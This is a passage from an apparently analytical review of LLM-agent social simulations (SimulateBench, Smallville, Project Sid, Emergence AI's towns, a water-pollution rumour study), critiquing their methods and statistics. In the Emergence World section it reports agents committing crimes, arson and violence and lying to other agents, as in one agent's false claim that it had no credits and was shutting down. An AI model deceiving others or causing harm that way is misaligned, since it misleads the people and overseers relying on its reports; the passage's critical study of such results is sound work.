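Later in 2023, Yang Xiao, Cheng and colleagues tried to measure believability without human raters. Their paper, *How Far Are LLMs from Believable AI?*, presented SimulateBench, a set of 65 character profiles and 8,400 multiple-choice questions. The characters came from the television series *The Simpsons*, *Friends*, *Breaking Bad* and *The Rings of Power*. Their profiles averaged 3,277 tokens, compared with 203 for the Smallville profile the researchers used for comparison.

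The researchers divided believability into two properties. Consistency was the share of questions about a character that a model answered correctly from that character's profile. Robustness was how little that share changed when they altered the character's age, surname, race or education and adjusted the questions to match. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and people supplied the correct answers.

Every question included an option saying there was not enough information to answer. This was the correct choice whenever the profile did not determine the answer, so the benchmark could detect invented details like those seen in Smallville.

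Of the ten models, GPT-4 had the highest consistency score, 0.77. GPT-3.5 scored 0.70, the best openly available model 0.62 and the weakest 0.46. These models are now several generations old, so the scores are of historical interest. The breakdown of the two leading models' scores is more informative than the totals:

| Questions about | GPT-4, answerable | GPT-4, unanswerable | GPT-3.5, answerable | GPT-3.5, unanswerable |
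|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed traits | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Social roles | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Relationships | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.91 | 0.31 |

GPT-4 almost never missed an answer that was in the profile, but when the profile contained no information about a relationship, it picked an invented answer 94 per cent of the time. GPT-3.5 was worse at finding facts but better at recognising when they were missing, so in this pair the stronger model was not less prone to embellishment.

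In one example, GPT-3.5 played Homer Simpson and gave his religion as Christian, although the profile did not mention his religion. Yang Xiao and colleagues suggest that the model may have inferred this from Homer's ethnicity, but they also note that models may have learned such answers in training. Recall is at least as likely an explanation, since the Simpsons go to church in the series.

The example also shows a problem with the measure. Homer knows his own religion, so he would be very unconvincing if he replied that there was not enough information. That option rewards careful reading of the profile, which is useful when a researcher needs agents to keep to the facts they were given. Seeming lifelike is a different quality, and no human raters judged these answers.

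The commercial models' scores changed little in the robustness tests. GPT-4's score stayed between 0.75 and 0.77 when the researchers changed Homer's year of birth from 1956 to 1985 or 2000, while LongChat-7B, an open model, dropped from 0.48 to 0.41 and 0.42. Robust models were not always accurate. Vicuna-7B's score varied less than that of the larger Vicuna-13B when Homer's age changed, but it gave fewer correct answers for every version of him.

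Yang Xiao and colleagues report that eight of the ten models did best when the character was white, and attribute this to bias in the training text. But Homer is white in the original profile, so the test cannot separate a preference for white characters from a preference for the familiar Homer. Many of the differences were only one or two hundredths. The main consistency scores also come from a single character, and the paper gives the same figures elsewhere as Homer's scores. The size of the benchmark is therefore little evidence of how far those scores apply to other people.

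### Believability in newer studies

Researchers still have no common test of believability. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 papers on game characters driven by language models. The papers used incompatible scales, and their user studies typically had about 25 to 30 participants, often students at one location. Sixteen papers did not compare their characters with anything else. Mian and colleagues add that the reported gains, including those in Smallville, have not been independently replicated.

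A single score can also hide uneven performance. In *An Empirical Evaluation of AI-Powered Non-Player Characters' Perceived Realism and Performance* (2025), players used a standard questionnaire to rate the suspects in a virtual-reality game. Behaviour, social relationships, intelligence and overall believability all scored above 7.5, which is good by the study's standard. Personality scored only 5.74, and agency, the sense that a character acts on its own initiative, scored 5.34. Smallville's raters gave one overall ranking, which does not show whether its agents had a similar weakness.

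Two game days is also a short period over which to judge believability. *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA* (Goel and Zhu, 2025) tested pairs of characters over 40 consecutive social episodes, such as persuading someone to give to charity. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1, and people played the same roles for comparison. When agents received the full transcripts of all earlier episodes, their believability fell over time, while that of the human players stayed high. Agents began to repeat themselves, copy the other character's personality or confuse the current episode with a past one.

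Replacing the transcripts with short summaries of each episode improved the agents considerably. For these models at least, having room for the full transcripts was not enough to keep a character believable.

GPT-4 scored the episodes in this study and at first missed much of the decline in believability. Goel and Zhu read the episodes themselves and found that its scores were too high, mostly late in the sequence. They then gave it a checklist of eight faults and deducted five points from a ten-point score for each one GPT-4 found. Their manual check found its judgments correct in 78 to 90 of 100 cases, depending on the fault. Because two faults reduce a perfect score to zero, the direction of the decline is more reliable than its size.

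Human raters also miss signs that a text was written by AI. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* that asking people whether a text sounds human sets a low bar. They had nine openly available models write replies to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit, then trained a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) to distinguish these from replies by real users. When the models were prompted in the usual ways, the classifier was right at least 85 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. After the researchers tuned the models and selected the most human-looking replies, it was still right 70 to 80 per cent of the time. Emotional tone was among the most persistent differences.

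Most of these models were small. Larger or newer ones may do better, although the one large model in the test did not. Not every detectable difference matters. A simulation of who attends a party may still work if its agents use too few emojis, but a simulation of an online quarrel probably needs the right amount of hostility.

The most direct evidence that believability can mislead comes from a small experiment. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used ten years of one volunteer's private chats to build several imitations of that person on a 7-billion-parameter model. The volunteer and the imitations answered the same 60 questions about daily life and personal opinions. Seven acquaintances and five strangers then ranked the answers by how likely they were to be the volunteer's. The strangers had only a basic profile of the volunteer, covering work, education and demographic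 details.

The strangers ranked one of the imitations above the volunteer's own answers. It used an unmodified language model that looked up relevant memories, much as a Smallville agent does. The acquaintances ranked the real answers first and this kind of imitation among the worst. Asked whether big or small cities appealed more, the volunteer simply chose big cities. The imitation's answer also favoured big cities but mentioned sometimes wanting the quiet of a small town, which was plausible for a person but not something the volunteer had said.

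The experiment had only one volunteer and twelve judges, too few to show how often such reversals occur. Guo and colleagues also treated each judgement as independent when testing the differences, although every judge made many of them, so their very small p-values overstate the certainty. Smallville's raters had more information than the strangers in this experiment, because they could see a replay and the agent's full memory stream. But none of them could judge as an acquaintance would, because agents such as Klaus Mueller are invented characters.

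## What was observed when simulated towns ran freely

The rater study tested what individual Smallville agents said in interviews. To see what the agents would do together, Park and colleagues also let all 25 interact for two game days without intervening. They measured whether news spread, whether agents got to know each other, and whether a group turned up for an event.

### News, acquaintances and a party

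At the start, only Sam Moore knew that he was running for mayor, and only Isabella Rodriguez knew about her Valentine's Day party. After two days, the researchers asked every agent whether it knew about the party and who was running for mayor. Eight of the 25 agents, counting Sam, knew of his candidacy, and 13, counting Isabella, knew of the party. To check that the agents who claimed to know had not made it up, the researchers searched their memory streams and in every case found the conversation in which the agent had heard the news.

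They describe this check only for agents that said yes. An agent can also hear something and fail to retrieve it when asked, as Rajiv Patel did with the election, so the news may have reached somewhat more agents than were counted. Even so, Park and colleagues are generous when they write that Sam's candidacy became the talk of the town, since two-thirds of the residents did not report having heard of it.

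It is harder to establish what the agents thought of Sam. In one conversation in the paper, Tom Moreno tells John Lin that Sam has worked hard and will get a lot of support. In another, Tom tells Isabella that Sam is out of touch with the community. John tells a user posing as a reporter that he, Tom and Yuriko have all agreed to vote for Sam. Real neighbours can be this inconsistent, but the paper does not say whether the conversations come from the same run. The measurements cover only who had heard the news, not whom anyone supported.

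To measure acquaintance, the researchers asked each agent at the start and again at the end whether it knew of each of the others. They counted two agents as connected if both said yes, and calculated the network density, which is the share of possible pairs that are connected:

density = 2 × connected pairs ÷ (agents × (agents − 1))

The 25 agents formed 300 possible pairs. Over two days, the network's density, the share of those pairs that were connected, rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 pairs to 222. The average agent went from four connections to nearly 18.

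The researchers also checked these answers against the memory streams and found that six of 453 (1.3 per cent) were hallucinated. One round of questions produces 600 answers, so the 453 are evidently a subset. They are probably the answers in which an agent claimed to know another at the end, because 222 mutual pairs would account for 444 of them.

The density measures only whether residents know of one another, which is weak evidence of friendship. In his persona, for example, John knows of his neighbours Tamara Taylor and Carmen Ortiz but has never met them. The size of the rise also depends on the starting point. Residents initially knew of only four others on average, which is unusually few for a small town and left a lot of room for growth.

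Twelve agents besides Isabella had heard about the party, and five of them attended it at Hobbs Cafe. The researchers interviewed the seven who stayed away. Three cited conflicts, including Rajiv, who was busy with an upcoming show. The other four said they were interested but had not planned to come.

Those four agents' absence could reflect a human-like lack of commitment or a failure of retrieval. If the invitation is missing from the summaries that the model uses to plan an agent's day, it can easily be missing from the plan. Counting the guests is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

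### What the researchers had planted

In their abstract, Park and colleagues trace the whole episode to a single user suggestion, that one agent wants to throw a party. In their fuller account they list two. They gave Isabella the intention to hold a party at Hobbs Cafe from 5 to 7 pm on 14 February, and they wrote into Maria Lopez's persona that she had a crush on Klaus Mueller. They also put Sam's candidacy, the other piece of news they tracked, in his starting memories.

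Nobody scripted the rest. Isabella invited friends and customers as she met them and spent the afternoon of the 13th decorating the café. She asked Maria for help, and Maria agreed. That night Maria invited Klaus, who accepted, and both came to the party.

Maria's invitation to Klaus is the most charming part of the story, but also the part most shaped by what the researchers wrote. A character with a secret crush hears about a Valentine's Day party, and the language model was trained on many stories that continue from there. No instruction told Maria to ask Klaus, yet few readers would have guessed anything else. Segregation on Schelling's board, by contrast, was a surprise, though the rule did not require it either.

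How news of the party spread is a better example of emergent behaviour. Who heard it depended on which agents happened to meet and what they chose to talk about, and neither the personas nor Isabella's instructions determined that in advance.

### Errors in the town

Park and colleagues report that the agents' behaviour became less plausible in some ways as the agents learned more. Many first chose the café for lunch, but some began having lunch at a nearby bar after they discovered it, although the researchers had intended the bar as a place to meet later in the day.

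Other errors came from customs that the map did not describe. The college dorm had a one-person bathroom, but some agents walked in while it was occupied, apparently because dorm bathrooms usually hold several people. A few agents entered shops that had closed at around 5 pm. The researchers suggest adding such customs to the descriptions of places, for example by calling the room a "one-person bathroom". That would probably work, but only for customs someone thinks to write down.

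The agents were also too polite. Mei Lin often greeted her husband formally, asked about his day and ended by saying it was good talking to him as always. Park and colleagues attribute this to instruction tuning, additional training that teaches a language model to follow instructions and be helpful.

Isabella's case is more serious. Other agents suggested adding a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event to her party. These ideas did not fit her character, but she rarely said no. Over time she adopted other agents' interests, and when the researchers asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it.

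Agents that welcome every conversation and rarely refuse a suggestion will probably meet more people and pass on more news than busy, shy or irritable ones would, which could affect the main results. Some of the 172 new connections may therefore reflect how OpenAI trained its model to treat customers. Nobody can say how many, because the study did not include a run with less agreeable agents.

### What one run can show

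The run cost thousands of dollars, which helps explain why Park and colleagues report only one. That run still shows that an intention given to one agent can lead several agents to gather, through conversations that nobody scripted.

A single run is not enough to tell how often the party would take place. Even if it happened in only one run out of twenty, there would be a 5 per cent chance of seeing it in the first. Having 25 agents does not help much, because they are not independent trials. One early conversation at the café can decide whether half the town hears about the party.

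Nobody ran a comparison town without reflection or planning, so it is unknown whether the party would still have happened.

The study also had no human comparison. Thirteen of 25 agents knew about the party after two days, but without figures for how such news travels among 25 real acquaintances, that could be fast, slow or about right. Park and colleagues rightly call their measurements descriptive.

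### Project Sid

Later projects ran larger societies for longer. In *Project Sid*, Ahn, Becker and colleagues (2024) at the company Altera placed between 10 and more than 1,000 agents in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make things from them. They aimed to measure progress towards a civilisation of AI agents.

The agents ran several processes at once, including memory, speech, goal-setting and a "social awareness" module that kept track of other agents. A central controller made the main decisions and passed them to the speech and action processes, so that an agent would not, for example, promise its neighbour a pickaxe and then go exploring instead.

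One experiment tested whether agents would divide labour among themselves. Ahn and colleagues put 30 agents with the same personality into one village for 20 minutes and gave them the same goal, to survive and create an efficient village. Every five to ten seconds, each agent generated a smaller goal. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model at the time, then read each agent's smaller goals in sets of five and assigned the agent a role.

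The agents all started with the same personality and goal, so nothing in their descriptions determined which role each would take. They became farmers, miners, guards, engineers and blacksmiths, and mostly kept to those roles. Their actions matched their roles. For example, farmers gathered seeds and guards crafted fences.

The division of labour depended on the social awareness module and on the goal the researchers set. Without the module, the agents drifted between roles and tended to choose the same ones. Scouts and strategists appeared when the researchers asked for a military society, and curators and collectors appeared when they asked for an artistic village.

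The prompt explains much of this. It listed what everyone else was doing and included instructions for each agent to choose a subgoal that served the village's goal, to keep its current subgoal unless it had none or had already accomplished it, and not to become a builder. Roles were therefore stable partly because the agents were instructed to keep them. The instructions may not have been sufficient, because roles did not last in the version without social awareness, but the experiment falls short of Ahn and colleagues' own requirement that specialisation should emerge "without explicit direction or constraints".

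The labels should also be read with some caution. The researchers classed an agent planning an automated farm as an engineer, but they acknowledge that it could equally have been classed as a farmer.

A second experiment gave 25 agents a constitution with a 20 per cent tax, which they paid by putting items from their inventories into community chests. Three more agents campaigned for or against the tax, and halfway through the run the 25 voted on amendments. Before the vote they paid about 20 per cent. In one run with anti-tax campaigners, the new constitution lowered the rate to between 5 and 10 per cent, and payments fell to 9 per cent. When the researchers kept the constitution fixed, payments did not change. The researchers repeated each condition four times, so this result is better supported than any from the free run in Smallville.

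The new tax rate came from the example configuration for an anti-tax campaigner, which says that the tax "should be around 5-10%". The agents influenced one another by carrying this figure from one character's description through a public debate into law, but they did not arrive at it themselves. They also paid almost exactly what the law required, although the simulation had no police. Some human societies come close to this level of compliance, but the agents may have complied because language models are trained to follow written instructions, including the tax law in this case.

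The best-known experiment followed the spread of a religion. *‘Digital humans’ in a virtual world* (2025), The Transmitter's interview with Altera's Robert Yang, introduces the project as a simulation of 1,000 agents. But runs of that size overloaded the game server and left some agents unresponsive, so the published results on culture and religion come from a single run with 500. Twenty were priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion, whose descriptions included instructions to convert others.

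Ahn and colleagues counted an agent as a direct convert once it had said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert once it had said "pasta" or "spaghetti". The number of converts was still growing after two hours, but agents could not lose convert status, so the count could never fall. The figures show how far the words spread but are weak evidence of belief, because an agent that said it rejected the Spaghetti Monster would also have counted as a convert.

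In the same run, different trends emerged in different towns, such as environmental projects in one and pranks in another. A language model's summary of the cultural themes in the agents' goals included "Oak Log Crafting Syndrome", described as a pattern of error, so malfunctions that agents copy from each other can look much like a shared culture.

Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that their agents lacked strong drives such as survival and curiosity, and that the simulation could not show how democracy or money might first arise because the underlying models had learned from human writing. They also found that their agents could progress in collecting items in the game with GPT-4o but not with older models.

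### The Emergence AI towns

In *Emergence World*, a study by the company Emergence AI, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) tested how changing the language model affected a simulated town. They built five copies of the town with ten agents each and ran them for 15 days. The agents had the same roles, rules and starting resources in every copy. Four towns each ran on a different commercial model, and the fifth used a mixture of all four.

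Life in these towns was harder than in Smallville. Agents lost energy constantly, needed credits to recharge and died if their energy reached zero. They could propose laws at a town hall, where a proposal needed 70 per cent approval to pass. Violence, theft and arson were illegal, but the software gave every agent commands to commit them.

The crime figures below come from the company's web report, Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and the rest from the paper.

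| Model | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | New constitutional articles | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 12 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixture | 352 | 3 | 15 | 12 |

The crime total for the mixed town is uncertain because Akkil and colleagues count only 237 crimes when they break the total down by agent, and they do not explain the difference.

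Crime alone does not seem to explain why the Grok town ended after about four days. Its ten agents committed 183 crimes, or about 4.6 per agent per day, though the rate would be somewhat higher after allowing for agents that died early. The Gemini town's 683 crimes over 15 days also come to about 4.6 per agent per day, but all of its agents survived. The GPT-5-mini town had almost no crime and died out within a week because its agents did not do what they needed to survive.

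Whether the Claude town succeeded depends on the measure. Its agents cast 332 votes, 98 per cent of them in favour, which Emergence AI itself describes as rubber-stamping. It also had the most confirmed deceptions. In a typical case, an agent told others that it had no credits and was about to shut down, when the town's accounts showed that it still had credits. The deception count is higher than the number of separate lies because a claim made to five agents counted five times.

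The prompts also encouraged conflict. Agents needed "influence", and the instructions listed punching and intimidating others as ways to gain it, along with hugging and writing good blog posts. Agents were then told that physical violence was criminal. The "conflict mediator", Anchor, was told that complacency was the enemy and that it should manufacture conflict. In the Grok town, another agent punched Anchor on the first day, and Anchor hit back with the cry "punch the complacency out!"

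All five towns had the same prompts, so the reward for punching cannot explain why they ended differently. But the crime totals are weak evidence of how violent any of these models would be in a town without that reward.

An agent's behaviour also varied with the other agents in its town. Kade, a "risk researcher", broke no rules in the all-Claude town. In the mixed town, still running on Claude, Kade committed three violations in 4,122 actions, all against Flora, a Gemini agent that had burned down Kade's home twice. In the Grok town, where Kade ran on Grok, 3.6 per cent of its actions were violations.

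Akkil and colleagues call this kind of change normative drift and suggest that agents adopt the norms of those around them, but Kade's three violations look more like retaliation. The evidence in the other direction appears stronger, though different roles could account for part of it. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6 per cent of their actions in their own town and in only 0.4 per cent in the mixed one. However, they filled all ten roles in their own town and only three in the mixed one, and Anchor's role was not among those three.

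The company says it ran each version several times and that the overall outcome for each model was consistent, although the numbers varied. It does not say how many runs there were or how much the numbers varied, and it publishes figures from one representative run per town. Both accounts include a disclaimer against drawing causal conclusions about the models. Most of the models were cheaper versions, chosen to limit the cost of long runs.

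### What dependence on the model means for claims about people

Headlines about these towns, such as Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, raised the question of whether AI agents would behave this way in the real world. For social simulation, the more important question is what researchers could learn about people from such a town.

A researcher using the town to test whether ten people with scarce resources would keep order would have concluded that they would with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but with Grok 4.1 Fast would have seen all ten die within days. Real people's behaviour does not depend on which model the researcher used, so these results cannot both be right, and nothing inside either town shows which is closer. Repeating the runs would not help because, if the company's account is correct, each town would end the same way as before.

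Without evidence linking each model to an actual population, the differences between the towns reflect how four companies built and trained their products. Human communities also differ, but that alone doesn't show that the models represent different cultures.

A stronger objection is that the prompt told these agents they were advanced AI agents and named the model they ran on, so they were not playing people. With detailed human personas, the four models might have behaved more alike. The towns therefore show that open-ended outcomes can depend heavily on the model, but not how much Smallville would have changed with a different one. Park and colleagues used a single model and left comparisons between models to future work.

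Older simulations also depend on their assumptions. Schelling's depended on a threshold, but he could state it, and a sociologist could try to measure it by asking people about their preferences. A language model contains no comparable figure for how readily a hungry agent steals, so researchers can find out only by running the simulation, and they have to run it again for each new model.

Researchers should at least run the same society on several models and distrust any result that changes with the model. Agreement between models would be encouraging, but it would not establish validity. The models learn from much of the same text, and companies train most of them to be helpful and polite, so they could all be wrong in the same way. Even a careful comparison may be hard to repeat a few years later because, as Akkil and colleagues warn, exact reproduction depends on whether companies still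 offer the same model versions.

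## The simulated water-pollution crisis of Xiao et al.

Nobody planted a disaster in Smallville. In November 2023, Xiao and colleagues published a simulation in which they put lead into a town's water supply and let the town recover. They then tested whether residents who remembered the crisis would react differently to a false rumour of another one. They wanted to make such experiments easy for social scientists who don't write software, by letting them describe the town, its people and the crisis in ordinary language. (Bushi Xiao, the first author, is not the Yang Xiao who built SimulateBench.)

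### The island town

The town has more than a hundred agents, all running on GPT-3.5. The researchers put it on an island so that they could largely ignore people moving in or out. They modelled its administration on American townships. The only full-time officials are a township head and a sheriff, and part-timers or volunteers do everything else. About a quarter of the residents work in farming and an eighth in fishing. The researchers included six unemployed residents as a source of instability.

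The town consists of areas, such as a commercial district, which divide into smaller places containing objects. It has no graphical map, and the agents read plain-language descriptions of the areas, places and objects.

At midnight, the model writes each agent's plan for the next day, with one action for every hour. It bases the plan on the agent's character, memories and reflections on the day just ended. Every five minutes of simulated time, the model decides what the agent will actually do, especially where the agent will go next. It weighs the need to visit each destination against the distance. If it rejects a proposed action, it proposes others until it accepts one. An agent can therefore drop its plan to work in the fields and go to the hospital instead.

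When two agents are in the same place, one can request a conversation if it decides the other is worth talking to, and the other can refuse. This could correct a weakness of Smallville, where agents welcomed almost every conversation and so may have spread news too easily. However, the paper does not report how often agents refused.

After a conversation, the software stores what each agent learned. In the paper's example, an agent named Karl chats with his grandson Tuvva, and Karl's new memory is that Tuvva had learned that "connecting with Grandpa Karl can lead to new and exciting experiences". This sounds too sentimental to be something a man would remember about his grandson. The researchers knew that safety training makes language models uniformly pleasant, and say that they "de-harmlessed" theirs to get a more varied population. They do not explain how they did this or test whether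 it worked.

A researcher can introduce an event in two ways. One is to edit the text that describes a place, so that agents who go there read about the change. The other is to edit an agent's memory to give it a secret task, such as spreading a rumour.

### Retrieving memories by time and meaning

The agents in Smallville retrieve memories by adding separate scores for recency, importance and relevance. Xiao and colleagues instead combined time and meaning in a single measure. As in Smallville, a language model (here an older one, BERT) turns each memory into an arrow, or vector, that represents its meaning. The software then multiplies the arrow by the time of the memory:

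memory vector = BERT(text) × (time in seconds × α)

It treats the query in the same way, using the time of the search, and ranks memories by:

score = −(distance between the two vectors) + β × importance

The model rates importance from 1 to 10, and α and β are settings that the researcher chooses. (The printed equation for similarity leaves out the minus sign, although the text includes it. Anyone who programmed the equation as printed would tend to retrieve the least similar memories.)

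Multiplying an arrow by a number changes its length but not its direction, so the direction represents meaning and the length represents time. The distance between two arrows depends on both. Suppose every arrow starts with a length of 1 and α is 1. The same text at times 1 and 3 gives arrows of length 1 and 3 in the same direction, so their tips are 2 apart. Two unrelated texts at time 1 give arrows at right angles, whose tips are √2, or about 1.41, apart. By this measure, the text at time 1 is closer to an unrelated text from the same time than to an exact copy of itself from time 3.

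In an actual search, the query comes after the memories, which makes the effect of time more complicated. If the search takes place at time Q and the memory dates from time M, then

distance² = Q² + M² − 2QM cos θ

where cos θ is the similarity in meaning, from 1 for identical texts to 0 for unrelated ones. In the invented example below, an agent searches its memory on day 3, with time counted in days.

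| Memory | Similarity (cos θ) | Day stored | Distance from query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.0 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Close match | 0.8 | 3 | 1.90 |
| Loose match | 0.5 | 1 | 2.65 |
| Loose match | 0.5 | 3 | 3.00 |

The close match from day 3 ranks above the exact match from day 1, so time can outweigh meaning. But among loose matches, the older memory ranks higher. For any similarity, the distance is smallest when M equals Q × cos θ, which for a loose match here is halfway through the period. The formula therefore favours the newest memories only when they match the query exactly. The researchers are unlikely to have intended this, since they wanted memories from similar times to be closer together.

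α also cannot control how strongly time counts, as it was meant to. It multiplies every distance by the same number, so it leaves their order unchanged and affects only their weight relative to importance. The paper does not give the values of α or β. The rumour experiment depends on agents recalling an earlier crisis, but the paper does not give enough information to work out which memories the software would have retrieved.

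### The stability test

Before introducing the crisis, the researchers tested repeatability by simulating the same day more than once from the same starting conditions and comparing where the agents went. They report a Spearman coefficient of 0.9387 (p ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁷⁶).

Spearman's coefficient measures how far two lists put their entries in the same order. With *n* pairs of values, and *d* as the difference in rank within each pair, it is

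r = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n(n² − 1))

It equals 1 if the two lists are in the same order and is close to 0 if they are unrelated. A result of 0.94 means values that were high in one run were nearly always high in the other.

The paper says that each pair of values belongs to one agent, but this seems inconsistent with the p-value. A coefficient of 0.9387 gives a p-value that small only with about 380 pairs, more than three times the number of residents. The lists probably contained the number of people in each place at each hour. If so, two runs could agree closely even if different people went to the hospital in each.

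The agreement between the runs is also less impressive than the p-value suggests. The p-value rules out only that the two runs had nothing in common, which was always unlikely because the residents had the same homes, jobs and starting memories in both. Most of them would sleep at home and go to work whatever they said to each other.

The researchers also ran a Kruskal-Wallis test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than those in another. They obtained H = 0.445, p = 0.505, which fits a comparison of exactly two runs. They concluded that the locations did not differ significantly and took this as support for stability. But a non-significant result does not prove that the locations were the same, because a test can miss a real difference. To show that they were similar enough, the researchers would have had to set the largest acceptable difference beforehand and then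 show that the actual difference was smaller.

If the values were headcounts, the test was also almost certain to show no difference. Suppose that at noon in one run ten people are at the harbour and none are on the farm, and in a second run the reverse is true. Each run supplies one 10 and one 0, and the test does not account for which place each number came from, so it shows no difference.

The researchers' third measure was better suited to the question. For each time of day, they counted the agents in each place in the two runs and calculated the distance between the two distributions. They could have checked whether the crisis changed the town more than chance did by comparing the distance between a normal run and a crisis run with the distance between two normal runs, but the paper does not include this comparison.

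All of these tests concern locations on an ordinary day, so they do not show whether conversations, friendships or the spread of a rumour would be the same in a second run. Those social outcomes are more likely to vary, because a single chance meeting can change who hears what.

### Five runs

The main experiment had five runs, labelled A to E. To save computing time, the researchers stored the agents' memories at the end of a run and used them to start a later one.

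| Run | Memories at the start | Water | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Personas only | Clean | Normal life |
| B | From run A | Polluted | Lead leaked from the desalination plant |
| C | From run B | Recovering | The authorities acted and the town gradually recovered |
| D | From run C | Clean | Four agents spread a false rumour of pollution |
| E | From run A | Clean | Four agents spread a false rumour of pollution |

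The residents in run D therefore remembered a real pollution crisis, and those in run E did not.

When lead entered the water, the number of people visiting the hospital rose by 226 per cent compared with run A. Visits rose by 131 per cent at the radio station and 56 per cent at the desalination plant, and 36 per cent more people were at home. Almost every place connected with industry, trade or farming had fewer visitors. These reactions are sensible, since sick or worried people see a doctor, look for news and miss work.

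These results are also what almost anyone would have predicted, and the language model's training data probably included many descriptions of similar events. The experiment shows that a few sentences about lead can change how a whole simulated town behaves without any new rules, which was one of the researchers' aims. Hospital visits tripled in the simulation, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would double, triple or rise tenfold in a real town.

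The researchers also extracted a timeline of what the local officials did during the crisis and suggest that it could be useful for qualitative research. This is surprisingly little for a study of public administration. The paper does not assess whether real officials would have acted the same way, or test whether a different response would have sped up the recovery.

### The rumour

In runs D and E, the water was clean, but the researchers secretly told four agents to spread a rumour that it was polluted. The rumour reached 23.4% of agents in the town where agents remembered the crisis and 7.4% in the town where they did not.

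The paper gives only the shares, but its employment figures make it possible to estimate the number of people. The percentages for farming, fishing, services and light industry all fit a population of 107, although the age groups fit 109 slightly better. With 107 people, the rumour would have reached roughly 25 in run D and 8 in run E. These estimates probably include the four agents who started the rumour. If so, it spread to about 21 others in run D and about 4 in run E.

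Visits to some places also rose. In run D, the largest rises were at the desalination plant (125 per cent), the town hall (118 per cent), the radio station (88 per cent) and the hospital (55 per cent). In run E, the largest rise was at the radio station (112 per cent), and the agents showed no particular interest in the desalination plant or the hospital. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the rumour revived memories of the lead poisoning and led the agents to return to the places involved.

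In run E, the number of visitors to the radio station more than doubled, although only about eight people had heard the rumour. The percentage increase was larger than in the town where the rumour spread widely, which is hard to reconcile with the other results. Perhaps the station normally had few visitors, or the rumour-mongers went there themselves. Visits may also vary a good deal between runs by chance, and repeating each run several times would have shown how much.

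The researchers also compared the networks of contacts between agents. The average degree is the mean number of contacts per agent, and the clustering coefficient measures how often an agent's contacts are also in contact with each other.

| Measure | A (normal) | B (polluted) | D (rumour, remembers crisis) | E (rumour, no crisis) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average degree | 1.326 | 1.157 | 1.641 | 1.282 |
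| Clustering coefficient | 0.187 | 0.192 | 0.117 | 0.215 |
| Share reached by rumour | – | – | 0.234 | 0.074 |

The researchers describe the fall in average degree during the pollution as sharp and attribute it to people staying at home or going to the hospital. In a network of 107 people, the fall would amount to a drop from about 71 links to about 62. They cite earlier research in which networks that spread rumours had more links per person and less clustering than ordinary ones. Compared with run A, run D fits this pattern but run E does not.

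### Whether memory explains the difference

Runs D and E used the same language model, town and four rumour-mongers. The researchers changed only the residents' initial memories, so those memories are the most likely reason for the difference. This supports the claim that stored memory affects behaviour inside the simulation. Such an effect is expected from the design, since the software puts retrieved memories into the text the model uses to generate an agent's actions.

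It is less clear that memories of the pollution made the difference. The residents in run D had lived through normal life, the crisis and the recovery, while those in run E had lived only through normal life. The software stores new relationships after conversations, so the residents in run D probably started with more acquaintances, and any rumour might have travelled further among them, even one unrelated to pollution. Their higher average degree is consistent with this explanation. The researchers could have tested it by giving the residents in run E an equally long history without a crisis.

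The way they traced the rumour may also have inflated the result. They searched conversations for words about water pollution. In run E, residents would have had little reason to use such words unless they had heard the rumour, but in run D they might also have been discussing the real crisis, and a keyword search cannot easily distinguish the two kinds of conversation. Tracing each claim back to the conversation in which an agent heard it, as Park and colleagues did in Smallville, would have avoided this problem.

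The researchers also did not report a run in which residents remembered the crisis, the water was clean from the start and nobody spread a rumour. The residents in run D might have kept visiting the desalination plant anyway, to check on it.

Finally, the paper reports no repeats of the crisis or rumour runs. Its abstract says that stored memory "significantly influences" decisions and social networks, but the paper gives no significance test for these runs. A simple test comparing 25 with 8 people out of 107 would give a p-value of about 0.001, but only by treating each resident as a separate trial. As in Smallville, the agents pass news to one another, so they are not independent. The proper unit is the whole run, and there was one of each kind.

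### Michael's lead leak and the calls to protest

The paper's most interesting evidence for memory is a conversation between Michael, one of the rumour-mongers in run D, and another resident, Ana. Michael is a rebellious 16-year-old who wants adults' attention, and he was instructed to invent a rumour about water pollution and disease. He told Ana that he had been thinking a lot about "the lead leak at the park", and she replied that it was definitely a serious issue.

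Michael's instructions did not mention lead or the park. The researchers infer that he added these details from his experience of the earlier crisis. If so, he mixed a real memory into a false story, much as people do, and made the story more convincing to anyone who remembered the same events.

The explanation is plausible for the lead, which had polluted the water in run B. However, lead is one of the best-known water pollutants, so GPT-3.5 could have come up with it without that memory. The park is harder to explain, because the lead had come from the desalination plant. Michael may have remembered a conversation about the park, or the model may have made up the detail, like Isabella's news of Sam's announcement in Smallville. The researchers could have checked which memories the software retrieved before Michael spoke, and whether he also mentioned lead in run E, where he had no such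 memories, but they report neither.

In run D, some rumour-mongers also began urging other residents to protest at the city hall. The researchers had neither asked for this nor expected it, and the same agents did not do so in run E. This is a better example of unscripted behaviour than Maria's invitation to Klaus in Smallville, because a protest was not the obvious next step in spreading a rumour. It also fits the rise in visits to the town hall. But there was only one run of each kind, so the protest could have depended on a single remark by one agent. Repeating run D ten times and counting the protests would have been a simple way to find out.

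### The comparison with Flint

The researchers based their scenario on the water crisis that began in 2014 in Flint, Michigan, where lead contaminated the drinking water and the authorities lost the public's trust by failing to act. In the simulated town, the lead came from an inferior replacement machine in the desalination plant.

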